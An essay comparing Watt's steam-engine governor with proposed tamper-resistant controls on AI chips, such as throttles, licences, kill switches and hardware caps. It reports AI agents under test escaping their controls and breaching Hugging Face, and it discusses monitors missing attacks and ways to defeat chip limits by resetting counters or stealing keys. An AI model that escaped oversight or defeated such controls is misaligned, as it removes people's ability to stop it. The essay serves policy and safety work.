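# Watt's Governor and Controls on AI Chips: Can Fixed Physical Controllers Serve as Tamper-Resistant Safety Layers?

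## What is being compared: engine governors and controls on AI chips

A governor is a device that measures a machine's speed and adjusts its power supply to keep the speed near a chosen value, called the set point. The best-known example is the governor James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the late eighteenth century. The engine's shaft spins a pair of weights, which swing outward as the shaft speeds up, and a linkage carries their movement to the steam valve. The shape of these parts determines how the steam supply changes with speed, so nobody can change that relationship by sending the engine a message.

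An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Since at least 2024, researchers in policy and computer engineering have proposed building controls into such chips, from a limit on how many other chips each one may connect to, to a switch that stops a chip when its permission lapses. Comparing these controls with Watt's governor raises the questions of whether a fixed physical controller could restrain an AI system whose software nobody can fully trust, and how much of the governor's reliability would carry over to a chip. No published work appears to make the whole comparison. The word "governor" can also mislead, because in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre uses it for the authority that grants permissions to chips, by default the company that sells them.

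### Why the question arises now

Most safeguards on AI models are software. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) divides them into two groups. Behavioural safeguards train a model to decline harmful requests, or filter its inputs and outputs. Access controls limit the files, programs and networks open to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. Both kinds run on the same machines as the model. An agent needs broad permissions to be useful, and those permissions may let it edit the settings that confine it. Ma and Forzani therefore treat a capable agent as an insider threat and look for a way to enforce limits at a level software cannot reach.

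In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes OpenAI's remedy, an added software monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff. The staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitor would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI. In ten trials on 40 simulated attacks, its monitoring missed the same half of the attacks every time and caught only 8 of them every time.

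Politicians have responded with proposals for "kill switches". Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would require developers of the most expensive models to keep the ability to shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It might not have covered the breach that prompted it, because it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. Cirrone (2026) reported in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order in September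 that also advances a kill switch proposal.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point out that a kill switch could act on hardware, software or network connections, and on anything from one chip to a whole data centre. The controls discussed here are in the chip or in the box around it.

### What AI chips do

An AI chip performs arithmetic on large tables of numbers. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. An H100, one such chip, has about 80 billion transistors. Its circuits are fixed when it is made, but what they compute depends on the programs a user loads. The chip also has firmware, which is low-level software stored on the device to run its basic functions. The manufacturer can usually update it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that when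 an H100 starts, it uses keys fused into the chip at the factory to verify that its firmware carries a valid digital signature. A chip's behaviour therefore depends partly on its wiring, as a governor's depends on its linkage, and partly on code that somebody can replace.

One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers join chips into clusters with very fast links. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of the scale. Such clusters are hard to hide. In 2024, the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, which announced a report by nineteen experts, described data centres that were already the size of several football fields and drew dozens of megawatts.

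The computing has two phases. In training, the cluster works for weeks or months to adjust the numbers that make up a model. In deployment, the finished model answers requests or works as an agent, using the same sort of chips, for as long as it is in use. Engineers call this second kind of computation inference. The agents that entered Hugging Face were trained models in deployment, so a limit only on training would not have stopped them once they existed.

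Training and deployment also call for different measurements. Rules on training are usually based on total computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A limit on deployment more naturally applies to a rate, in FLOP per second. Keep the Future Human proposes both kinds of limit. By that essay's rough figures, about 1,000 H100s perform 10^18 FLOP per second, so they would need 10^25 / 10^18 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the European threshold. Watt's governor responds to engine speed, which is a rate, and keeps no record of total revolutions. A cap on total training computation therefore needs a memory to store the running total, which the governor lacks.

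A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or its enclosure that reports on how people use the chip, or restricts that use. Examples from O'Gara and colleagues include reports on the amount of computation in a training run, checks on which chips connect to each other, proof of a chip's location, and "offline licensing", under which a chip works only while it holds a licence, a signed digital message that permits it to run for a set amount of time or work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes another design, which would seal each chip in a protected box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. Only the mechanisms that restrict use are comparable to a governor, because the others only provide information.

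Ansari surveys 20 hardware-level mechanisms, a broader group than on-chip controls that includes administrative measures such as billing records, site inspections and export controls. Most of the mechanisms already in use are administrative. Ansari classes on-chip counters and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Steam engine governors have been in service for two centuries, while controls on AI chips are, for now, largely drawings and simulations.

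### Four devices that are easy to confuse

People who write about AI safety use "governor", "cap", "brake" and "kill switch" loosely. Engineers would separate four devices.

Watt's governor is a regulator, a device that holds a quantity at a set value. It kept steam engines at the constant speed factory machinery needed by continuously adjusting the steam supply, admitting more when the engine slowed under load and less when the load came off. A control on AI chips would only restrict computation, as the governor restricts steam when the load comes off. Nobody proposes a device that also pushes the chips harder when work slackens, to hold computation at a steady level.

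A limiter keeps a quantity from exceeding a set value and otherwise does nothing. German carmakers fit limiters that hold many of their models to 250 km/h, and these have no effect at 120 km/h. Among chip proposals, the "compute caps" in the University of Cambridge announcement limit how many chips each chip can connect to. The graded throttle that Ma and Forzani simulated, which slows a chip by restricting its use of its own on-chip memory, is a limiter with several settings. A signal from outside selects the level of restriction, and no part of the circuit measures the resulting speed and corrects for it, as a governor would.

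An interlock prevents an action unless a safety condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not start with its door open. The Cambridge announcement suggests applying the same idea to AI with a "start switch" that would let a particularly risky training run begin only after several parties had consented, an arrangement already used for nuclear weapons. Ansari knows of no prototype and considers the idea speculative.

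An off-switch stops the machine. Some off-switches trip automatically, like the overspeed device in a lift, which stops the car if it exceeds a preset speed. Lift engineers also call this device a governor. Other off-switches wait for a command. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg, who directs a research centre on AI safety at Berkeley, told Hall that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, but that such a switch for AI remains more aspiration than reality. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that cutting off one site is technically trivial, because it only requires unplugging a cable, but that doing so worldwide is close to impossible.

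A command to stop may never reach a chip whose location is unknown. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run. An owner can't keep the chip running by disconnecting it from the network, because the permission would stop arriving. Engineers call a device fail-safe if losing power, signal or parts leaves the machine in a safe state, and a dead man's switch is fail-safe against loss of signal.

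Most proposed controls on AI chips are limiters or off-switches, and some are both. For example, a chip with a metered allowance runs at full speed until the allowance runs out and then stops, so the same circuit limits the chip's total work and switches it off.

These controls differ in whether someone has to notice the danger. A governor senses the quantity it controls and acts without anyone's judgement, as does a simple limiter. An off-switch that works by command or by withheld permission needs someone to detect the trouble and decide whether to act. If a monitor misses half of a set of attacks, even the strongest switch will not act on that half. Ma and Forzani reasonably leave detection as a separate research problem, but this means their throttle corresponds only to the governor's valve, and somebody else must supply the sensing that the governor's spinning weights provide.

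### Who might try to defeat the control

The buyer of a Watt engine wanted the steady speed that the governor gave, and had no reason to tamper with it. A safety layer for AI computing may face three parties who want to disable or bypass it.

The first is the chip's owner, or whoever has the chip after it is stolen or smuggled. They have time, tools and as many chips as they can afford to ruin. Petrie designs mainly against a covert project to unlock tens of thousands of chips on a budget of about a billion dollars, and says the harder case is a state with physical access to the chips.

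An outside attacker does not hold the chip and goes after the system around it. They could steal the keys that sign licences and issue unlimited permission, or destroy every copy of the keys and disable the chips for good. An off-switch thus creates a new target, and Petrie makes it a design goal that nobody can use the mechanism to block legitimate work.

The AI system running on the chip is the newest of the three parties. It can write code, change settings and reprogram whatever accepts a program, but it cannot physically probe a circuit by itself. Ma and Forzani consider a hostile model, a hostile human who has the chip, or both together, and assume that neither can alter the circuitry. That assumption is reasonable for the model alone, but whether a human with a laboratory can alter the circuitry is the question in dispute. The parties can also overlap in less obvious ways, as when an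 owner lets an agent administer a cluster and so gives it some of the owner's powers, perhaps including the power to install firmware.

### The argument in four premises

The case for physical controllers as a safety layer rests on four premises:

1. Software cannot change a rule held in physical form.
2. The danger passes through a physical quantity that such a device can sense and cut.
3. The owner cannot remove or defeat the device cheaply and unseen.
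4. The rule will not need changing faster than owners replace the hardware.

If all four premises hold, a controller in the chip would keep AI computing within its limit even if every program on the machine worked against it. None of the premises is obviously true or false of chips, and the following sections test them in turn.

The premise about software is almost trivially true of a steel linkage, but for a chip it depends on where the rule is implemented. Petrie first proposed an off-switch in firmware, as the quickest to deploy, then moved to dedicated circuits. In the later design, the key used to check licences is stored in mask ROM, memory whose contents are fixed at manufacture by the chip's physical pattern. Even there, the amount of work the chip is allowed to do varies with the messages it receives.

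Watt's governor measures engine speed, which is closely tied to the danger because an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. The amount of computation is less directly tied to the danger from AI. It does have three properties that, according to Ansari, data and algorithms lack: large-scale computing is detectable because it draws so much power, excludable because sellers can withhold the chips, and quantifiable in FLOP. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts AI with uranium, because inspectors can measure enrichment but would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguishes permitted computation from prohibited computation. *Keep the Future Human*, which favours hard caps, acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability and that capability is a proxy for risk.

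The words "cheaply and unseen" set a deliberately modest standard for resistance to the owner. A tamper-resistant device is expensive or difficult to alter, even for someone who holds it, while a tamper-evident device shows traces of alteration that an inspector can find. Ansari argues that AI hardware should aim for tamper-evidence, on the model of international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute tamper-proofing.

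Timing may be the weakest point. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop counters built into chips, and a further 4 years before enough chips carry them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The computing power behind the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. If that pace held, it would grow roughly 2,000-fold (2^11) over the shorter period and 65,000-fold (2^16) over the longer, and a limit etched into the first chips would be out of date. A fixed cap could then be too tight for ordinary work and, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, also too loose for dangerous work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips already sold would meanwhile run for years with few or no guarantees.

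## How Watt's governor measures speed and corrects it

Seventeenth-century windmills used spinning weights to regulate the distance and pressure between their millstones, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Centrifugal Governor*. Watt adapted the device to steam engines in 1788 at the suggestion of his business partner, Matthew Boulton, although *Governors and the Governing of Prime Movers* (W. Trinks, 1919) dates the invention to 1784. A factory engine's load changed whenever a worker connected or disconnected a machine. By about 1868, some 75,000 governors were in use in Britain.

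### From the shaft to the steam valve

The governor is part of a loop that begins and ends at the engine's shaft:

1. The shaft turns an upright spindle through gears or a belt, so the spindle's speed is always the same multiple of the engine's.
2. Two arms hang from the spindle, each with a heavy ball at its end. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and therefore upward.
3. The arms move a sleeve, a collar that slides along the spindle.
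4. A linkage of rods and levers carries the sleeve's movement to a valve in the steam pipe. As the balls rise, the valve narrows.
5. With less steam the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

507 Movements' *Movement 161* has an animation of one version, with the gears at the top of the spindle and the sliding collar at the bottom.

Control engineers divide such a loop into sensing, comparison and actuation. In Watt's governor, the balls do both the sensing and the comparison. Rotation drives them outward and gravity pulls them down until the two effects balance at some height. The linkage and valve are the actuator. The gear ratio, the way the arms hang and the point where the linkage attaches to the valve together determine the desired speed, which no single component holds. A mechanic can change that speed only by altering a part, for instance by adding a weight to the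 sleeve.

The loop corrects the engine's speed regardless of what changed it. A hotter fire and a lighter load both make the engine run faster, and in either case the governor narrows the valve. Trinks considers this a very great advantage that outweighs the drawback of the speed having to change a little before the governor acts. Some nineteenth-century inventors tried to avoid that drawback by measuring the load and adjusting the steam to match, but Trinks lists their machines among the discarded types. Much of the governor's appeal as a model for AI safety is that it can correct the speed without identifying what changed it.

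The governor's weak point is the belt that drives its spindle. If the belt breaks, the balls drop and the valve opens fully, just as if the engine had stalled. An engine with little load would then race, so Watt's governor does not fail safely when it loses its speed measurement.

### How speed becomes height

The height at which the balls settle depends on the speed in a simple way. Take one ball of mass m on an arm that hangs from a pivot on the spindle's axis. Let h be the vertical distance from the pivot down to the ball, r the ball's distance from the axis, α the angle between the arm and the vertical, and ω the spindle's speed in radians per second (one revolution is 2π radians). Ignoring friction and the weight of the arm, only gravity and the tension T in the arm act on the ball. In steady rotation the upward part of the tension supports the ball's weight, and the inward part keeps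 the ball moving in a circle:

T cos α = mg

T sin α = mω²r

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan α = ω²r/g. The geometry of the arm also gives tan α = r/h, so

h = g/ω²

The mass has cancelled out, and so has the length of the arm.

At 60 revolutions per minute (rpm), ω is 6.283 radians per second and h is 9.81/39.48, or about 0.248 m. At 66 rpm, h falls to about 0.205 m. A 10 per cent rise in speed therefore lifts the balls by 4.3 cm, which is more than enough to work a valve. The arm's length determines only the speed at which the balls begin to lift. A 0.30 m arm hangs straight down, and the governor does nothing, until g/ω² drops below 0.30 m at about 55 rpm.

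The simple design suits slow spindles. At 300 rpm the balls hang only 1 cm below the pivot, and a 10 per cent rise in speed lifts them by less than 2 mm. Charles Porter's 1858 governor solved this by putting a heavy load on the sleeve, so small balls could spin fast and still move a useful distance.

The linkage converts a change in the balls' height into a change in steam flow. In a common arrangement, two lower arms as long as the upper ones join the balls to the sleeve. The sleeve then hangs 2h below the pivot and moves twice as far vertically as the balls, or 8.6 cm between 60 and 66 rpm. If the levers are proportioned so that this movement takes the valve from fully open to shut, the engine gets full steam at 60 rpm, none at 66, and intermediate amounts at speeds between them. This relation between speed and steam is the governor's control rule. Levers of other proportions would spread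 the same valve travel over a wider or narrower range of speeds.

### Why the speed does not quite return

Suppose this engine is running at 60 rpm with the valve fully open when workers disconnect half its load. It now needs about half the steam, so the valve must stay partly closed. The balls must stay raised to hold it there, which requires the engine to run faster than before. If the steam supply is proportional to the valve opening, the engine settles at about 63 rpm and stays there until the load changes again.

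In 1866 the engineer William Siemens, in *On Uniform Rotation*, objected that a device which depends on a permanent change of speed hardly deserves the name "governor". He called it a "moderator" because it only reduces fluctuations. He also thought most makers built it badly. They hung the arms from pivots on either side of the spindle, which increases the change of speed needed for a given change of angle, whereas crossing the arms at the spindle reduces it.

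Two years later the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, expressed the objection as an equation. Let v be the engine's speed and V its normal speed. P is the driving effort, R is the resistance of the load, and M is the machine's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to speed up or slow down. F is the strength of the correction, meaning the amount by which the device reduces the drive for each unit of excess speed. Then

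M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

Once the speed has settled, the left side is zero and

v = V + (P − R)/F

If F is 10 units per rpm and a lighter load raises P − R by 30 units, the engine settles 3 rpm faster. Doubling F halves the error to 1.5 rpm, but no finite F removes it. A machine under steady pressure can therefore stay above its nominal safety limit indefinitely, so a designer who uses a moderator must set that limit below the dangerous level by at least the largest expected error.

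Maxwell reserved the word "governor" for devices that restore the correct speed exactly. These have an additional moving part that keeps increasing the resistance while the engine runs too fast and reverses when it runs too slow, so the part can come to rest only at the correct speed. Watt's device is still called a governor, but it does not meet Maxwell's definition.

Maxwell's distinction also matters for caps that need a running total, which Watt's device cannot keep. In Maxwell's true governors, the position of the extra part depends on how far the speed has been off and for how long. A machine can therefore keep a running total without a stored program, as long as some part holds its position.

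Governors have also served as limiters. Trinks gives the example of ships, where the water's resistance grows roughly as the square of the speed, so each supply of steam produces only one speed and the crew can adjust the steam by hand. The governor is needed only to stop the engine from running away if the load suddenly disappears.

### When the correction makes matters worse

Maxwell studied what happens between a disturbance and the return to steady running. He found that the disturbance may grow steadily, die away steadily, swing back and forth more and more widely, or swing less and less until it stops. A good governor allows only disturbances that die away, either steadily or in shrinking swings. Maxwell remarked that inventors generally ignored the swings because they focused on how the machine was supposed to act.

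Maxwell's main example was a governor that Fleeming Jenkin had built for electrical experiments. Weights on the main shaft press against the rim of a loose wheel. When the shaft runs too fast, friction turns the wheel, which tightens a brake on the shaft. A hanging weight pulls the wheel the other way and releases the brake when the speed drops. Jenkin could adjust the strength of the regulation. As he increased it, the machine corrected itself faster and faster, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called a "dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked.

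Let x be the angle through which the machine has turned and y the angle through which the loose wheel has turned. Maxwell's equations for the machine and the wheel are

M d²x/dt² = P − R − F(dx/dt − V₁) − Gy

B d²y/dt² = F(dx/dt − V₁) − Y dy/dt − W

P and R have the same meaning as before. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | moment of inertia of the machine |
| B | moment of inertia of the loose wheel and the parts that move with it |
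| V₁ | lowest speed at which the governor acts |
| F | turning force between shaft and wheel for each unit of speed above V₁ |
| G | braking force added for each unit of the wheel's movement |
| Y | viscous resistance to the wheel's movement, for each unit of its speed |
| W | turning force from the hanging weight |

When the wheel is at rest, the second equation reduces to dx/dt = V₁ + W/F. This equation contains neither P nor R, so the final speed no longer depends on the load, and the moderator's lasting error is eliminated.

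To find out whether the machine ever reaches that speed, Maxwell looked for disturbances that change with time as e^(nt). The possible values of n are the solutions of

MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0

Every disturbance dies out if all the solutions have negative real parts, which requires

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B

If M, B, F and G are all 1, the condition becomes (1 + Y)Y > 1, so the damping Y must exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. When Y is 1, each swing is roughly a third the size of the one before, but when Y is 0.5, each is about 40 per cent larger, until the parts reach the end of their travel. A stronger brake needs more damping, so raising the brake strength G from 1 to 4 raises the minimum Y from 0.62 to 1.56. Maxwell's remedy was to hang the weight in a thick liquid, which increases Y.

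The governors with Y at 0.5 and Y at 1 are equally fixed and physical, and no message could reprogram either, yet one steadies the engine and the other shakes it. A physical form protects a rule from remote changes, including changes that would correct a bad rule.

From about 1850, engine makers tried to eliminate the lasting error with "isochronous" governors, which CodeCogs' *Engine Governors* defines as balancing at the same speed whatever the position of the balls. The slightest departure from that speed sends the balls to one end of their travel or the other. Trinks reports that one such design, the parabolic governor, worked perfectly on a test block. On real engines, operators found these governors worthless because they made the speed swing continually above and below the desired value, a fault known as hunting. The cures were oil-filled dampers and, in many cases, concealed springs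 that restored some of the speed variation the inventors had removed. Trinks blames a habit of studying the governor separately from the engine it would control.

Another design failed because it measured changes in speed instead of speed itself. It used a loose heavy wheel that lagged behind when the shaft sped up and ran ahead when the shaft slowed. The wheel responded at once to a sudden change, but it only resisted changes from the engine's current speed and had no set speed to restore. A gradual change produced too little force to overcome friction, so the engine could drift until it stalled or wrecked itself. Trinks calls this governor, too, worthless when used alone.

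Hunting requires a loop in which the correction affects the next measurement. A cap that stops a chip after a fixed amount of work has no such loop, so it cannot hunt. A loop would form if a monitor used the chip's current behaviour to tighten and loosen a throttle like the one Ma and Forzani simulated. A delay in the monitor could then cause overshooting, much as the inertia of Jenkin's wheel did. Testing the throttle without its monitor, or on a chip without realistic work, would not reveal this fault.

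### The force needed to move the valve

Siemens had a second objection to Watt's design, which he thought harder to fix. While the engine runs steadily, the forces on the balls cancel, leaving no force to move the valve. When the load drops, the engine must speed up until the balls pull hard enough to overcome the friction of the valve and linkage. By then it is running considerably faster than the new valve position requires, so the valve closes too far, and the speed rises and falls several times before it settles.

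Trinks describes a governor as "both a measuring device and a motor", and calculates how weak a motor it is. The outward force on the balls is proportional to the square of the speed, so a 1 per cent change in speed changes the force by about 2 per cent. If a governor's sleeve needs a force of 250 pounds to lift it when the spindle is still, a drop in speed from 300 to 297 rpm provides only 2 × 0.01 × 250, or 5 pounds, to move the valve. A valve that needed 10 pounds would not move until the speed had changed by 2 per cent, or 6 rpm.

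Friction inside the governor also creates a band of speeds within which the sleeve does not move. Trinks puts this band at up to 4 per cent under average conditions. In one experiment, Trinks attached an unbalanced spinning weight to the collar of an ordinary Watt governor to make it vibrate. The governor had moved in jerks as the speed changed, but the vibration removed practically all the sticking.

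Later designers separated measuring the speed from moving the valve. Siemens and his brother Werner had proposed one such design 23 years before his paper. Their governor had a heavy pendulum that a falling weight kept circling at a constant speed. Gears compared the pendulum's rotation with the engine's, and any difference moved the valve immediately, because the pendulum's momentum supplied the energy to push it. The Astronomer Royal used a governor of this type to drive instruments with nearly the regularity of a chronometer, but Siemens admitted that it needed delicate adjustment and frequent attention. Unlike Watt's governor, it had a distinct part, the pendulum, that represented the desired speed.

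The more general solution was the relay governor, in which the small force from the balls only releases a larger one. According to Trinks, the larger force could come from the engine's own motion, from fluid pressing on a piston or from an electromagnet. Relay governors can move heavy valves, but they need an extra power source and an extra connection. Either can fail, and someone who wants the engine to run faster can tamper with either.

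Controls on AI chips would have to follow the relay pattern. A count of arithmetic operations exerts no force, so a circuit that detected too many of them would have to signal a separate part to slow or stop the chip. In Watt's governor, the moving balls both measure the engine's speed and supply the force that corrects it, so there is no signal between the two to intercept. A chip would lack that protection even if its rule could not be changed.

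### Does the governor compute?

Philosophers of mind have argued about whether Watt's governor is a kind of computer. In 1995 Tim van Gelder used it as an example of a machine that performs a complicated task without computing, and suggested that minds might work in a similar way. William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the governor has one feature people associate with computers, because part of it represents the engine's speed.

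Van Gelder imagined how a modern engineer might do Watt's job with a computer. The device would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the pressure change needed and the valve setting to produce it, and adjust the valve. Then it would start again. It would work in a sequence of steps, using symbols for speed and pressure. Watt's governor has neither steps nor symbols. The speed affects the arms at the same time as the arms, through the valve, affect the speed.

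Bechtel agreed with van Gelder that the governor does not work in a sequence of steps, but argued that the angle of its arms represents the flywheel's speed to the valve. On his account, something represents a quantity if it stands in for that quantity and another part uses it as a stand-in. The valve cannot respond to the speed directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form the linkage could use. Van Gelder had pointed out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representation. Bechtel answered that their explanations still rely on the arms standing in for the speed, which is too obvious in such a simple machine to need mentioning.

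Van Gelder's more technical objection was that the arms always lag behind a changing speed, so the angle does not even correspond to it except when the engine is running steadily. The equation for the arms' motion shows how much this matters. With l for the length of an arm and c for the friction at its hinge, it is

d²α/dt² = ω² sin α cos α − (g/l) sin α − c dα/dt

When the arms are still, both rates of change are zero and the equation reduces to l cos α = g/ω², the earlier formula for height. When they are moving, calculating the speed requires the angle, its rate of change and its acceleration. The linkage passes on only the angle, so the valve acts on a slightly outdated reading. Bechtel replied that a representation can lag or be wrong and still be a representation.

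Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the arms and the engine continuously determine each other's behaviour, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another. Bechtel saw no conflict, since a part can stand for a quantity and also help to change it. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, agreed with van Gelder about the governor but denied that it tells us much about minds.

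Bechtel's argument about the arms is stronger, because it is hard to explain why Watt added them except to convey the engine's speed to the valve. For safety, however, it matters more whether a controller contains a stored instruction that somebody could rewrite, and the two philosophers do not disagree about that. Van Gelder's imaginary computer would store the desired speed as a number and its procedure as a program, and a person or program with access to its memory could change both. The arm angle in Watt's governor may represent the engine's speed, but nothing in the governor represents the rule for adjusting the valve.

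On Bechtel's view, the governor's arms represent the engine's speed, so another way to defeat the governor is to make them misrepresent it. If the belt that drives the spindle slips, or someone deliberately loosens it, the spindle turns too slowly, the balls hang too low and the valve admits too much steam, even though the rule linking the arms to the valve hasn't changed. Similarly, a chip with a limit that nobody can edit could still fail to enforce it if someone falsified the count.

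A controller can compute and still be safe from rewriting. An engineer could build van Gelder's procedure into a circuit with no writable program and the desired speed fixed in its wiring. The circuit would measure, compare and calculate in sequence, as a computer does, but it would contain no instruction that a message could change.

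## What it means for a controller not to be reprogrammable

The first premise is that software cannot change a rule held in physical form. This is harder to judge for a chip than for Watt's linkage, because a designer could put a limit in the chip's wiring, permanent code, replaceable code or a setting. A workable definition is that a controller is not reprogrammable if no message it can receive changes the rule it applies.

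A message here is any signal that reaches the device through its inputs, such as a network link, a USB port or memory it shares with other programs. The rule is how the device responds to the quantity it is meant to control.

A controller is fixed with respect to a limit if the limit, written down first as a statement about the machine, stays true whatever messages arrive. One such statement is "this chip stops after 10^20 operations", which is about 28 hours' work for an H100. Defining the limit first is necessary because any computer could be described as a fixed rule working on changing data. The factory fixes a processor's circuits, and no program alters how they add two numbers. Suppose a circuit stops the chip when a count reaches the limit L. If L is part of the wiring, no message affects it. If L is in a register, a small memory that software can write to, a program can replace 10^20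 with 10^30. The statement is then false, although the circuit's transistors are unchanged.

Being impossible to reprogram is different from having no software. The start-up code in a phone's processor is software, but nobody can rewrite it after manufacture. A circuit with no program may still have a settings register that any program can overwrite. Keeping a device off the network does not prevent reprogramming either, since people can reprogram disconnected machines with a USB stick.

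A controller that meets this definition can still be adjusted by hand. A mechanic can change an engine's speed by adding a weight to the governor's sleeve, but this isn't reprogramming because it doesn't involve sending the governor a message. The controller can also still be tampered with, since somebody with a laboratory might cut or join the wires of a chip that no message can reprogram. The definition therefore deals mainly with remote attackers and with the AI system itself.

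### From linkages to firmware

Engineers can implement a rule in many physical forms. The table lists seven, from the hardest to change by sending a message to the easiest.

| Where the rule is held | What would change it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Linkage geometry | a different arm, gear, lever or weight | a mechanic at the engine |
| Melting alloy | a plug made of a different metal | whoever fits or replaces the plug |
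| Fixed-function circuit | a new chip design, or surgery on the wiring | the designer or the factory; later, only a specialised laboratory |
| Mask ROM | a new memory pattern at the factory, or a flaw that diverts the processor from the code | the designer or the factory; anyone who finds such a flaw |
| Antifuse | writing to links that are still blank | the manufacturer; later, anyone who can reach the writing circuit |
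| Signed firmware | an update with a valid signature | the holder of the signing key, including a thief |
| Ordinary firmware | any update | the owner, an intruder, or a program with administrator's rights |

The melting alloy is the kind used in a fusible plug, a stopper in a steam boiler that melts and releases steam if the metal around it overheats. The alloy's composition determines the temperature at which it melts.

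This ordering does not show how hard each controller is to alter with tools. A mechanic can alter a linkage in an afternoon, whereas altering the wiring of a modern chip takes rare equipment and may ruin the chip.

Fixed-function circuits and mask ROM are both patterns in the silicon, but mask ROM holds instructions that a processor carries out. The processor keeps its working data, including its place in the program, in writable memory. A malformed message can sometimes corrupt that memory and divert the processor to other instructions, even though the ROM is unchanged. A circuit that only compares two numbers runs no instructions, so a message cannot divert it in this way.

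An antifuse starts as a 0, and writing to it permanently turns it into a 1. A limit stored as 0101 (five) can therefore still become 0111 (seven) or 1101 (thirteen), but never 0001 (one). If a larger number means a looser limit, the unwritten antifuses are a weakness. A designer can fix this by also storing the opposite pattern, 1010, and having the circuit stop the chip unless the two patterns remain opposites. Raising the limit would then require turning a 1 back into a 0. Petrie's choice of mask ROM for the off-switch's key avoids the problem because mask ROM can't be misconfigured after manufacture.

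Some designers choose signed firmware on purpose. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a secure processor whose firmware enforces whatever rules an international group has agreed. They want the rules to be changeable because nobody can predict which ones AI will need. An update would require signatures from k of n authorised parties, but it could also change the list of parties and the number of signatures required. If the threshold were five of seven, five parties could approve an update that handed control to one of them. A more permanent element of the proposal is the option for chips to return to basic firmware that limits only the size of clusters. This would protect owners against ever stricter rules but would not stop the signatories from relaxing them.

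Real chips combine several of these forms. One example is OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, the part of a computer that checks other code before letting it run. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenTitan starts. Code in ROM checks the next stage of code against public keys in one-time-programmable memory. That stage, which its makers can replace, then checks the owner's firmware. A limit in the owner's firmware would last only until that firmware was replaced, even though the code in ROM is fixed.

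### Three borderline controllers

Take a governor whose weights anyone can swap with a spanner. The weight of the balls makes no difference in Watt's plain design, where h = g/ω², but it does in Charles Porter's loaded governor. If each ball has mass m, the load on the sleeve has mass M, and the upper and lower arms are equal, then

h = ((m + M)/m) × g/ω²

With 5 kg balls and a 20 kg load, the fraction (m + M)/m is 5, and the balls hang 0.248 m below the pivot at about 134 rpm. If a mechanic fits 2.5 kg balls, the fraction becomes 9, and the engine has to reach 180 rpm before the balls rise to the same height and close the valve as far, so the set point has risen by a third. The linkage still narrows the valve as the speed rises, and no message can alter either that response or the set point. This governor is therefore not reprogrammable, but anyone with physical access to the engine can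 change its set point. They would have to visit every engine to do so, whereas one signed update can change the firmware of ten thousand chips.

A circuit with a public key in mask ROM is harder to classify. The holder of the matching private key can sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. If the circuit acts on any signed message, including one that contains new rules, its wiring fixes only whose instructions it follows. It then works like signed firmware whose public key cannot be changed.

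Petrie's circuit is more restrictive because a signed message can only add to an allowance of operations. The wiring therefore also fixes the rule that the chip stops when the allowance runs out, although the key holder can keep adding to it. A designer could also wire in a ceiling on the allowance. With a ceiling of 10^20 operations, nobody could license an H100 for a year in advance, but the key holder could still send a new licence every day.

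If a thief obtains the private key, nobody can revoke the matching public key in mask ROM. *TID-220*, an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of threats to embedded devices, gives Siemens S7-1500 industrial controllers as an example. Every controller in the series has the same secret material in its root of trust, so an attacker can use the chip from one to produce altered firmware that another will run. The chip in Petrie's design holds only the public key, so it has no secret to extract, but a theft from the authority that signs licences would be just as hard to undo.

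A fixed-function circuit that stops the chip when a counter reaches 10^20 is still reprogrammable, by the definition above, if software can write to the counter. A program that resets the counter to zero whenever it reaches 9 × 10^19 can keep the chip running indefinitely, so the statement "this chip stops after 10^20 operations" is false even though the circuit works perfectly. The wiring fixes how the circuit responds to the number in the counter, but not how that number relates to the work the chip has done. A slipping belt similarly gives a governor a false speed reading, but somebody has to loosen the belt by hand.

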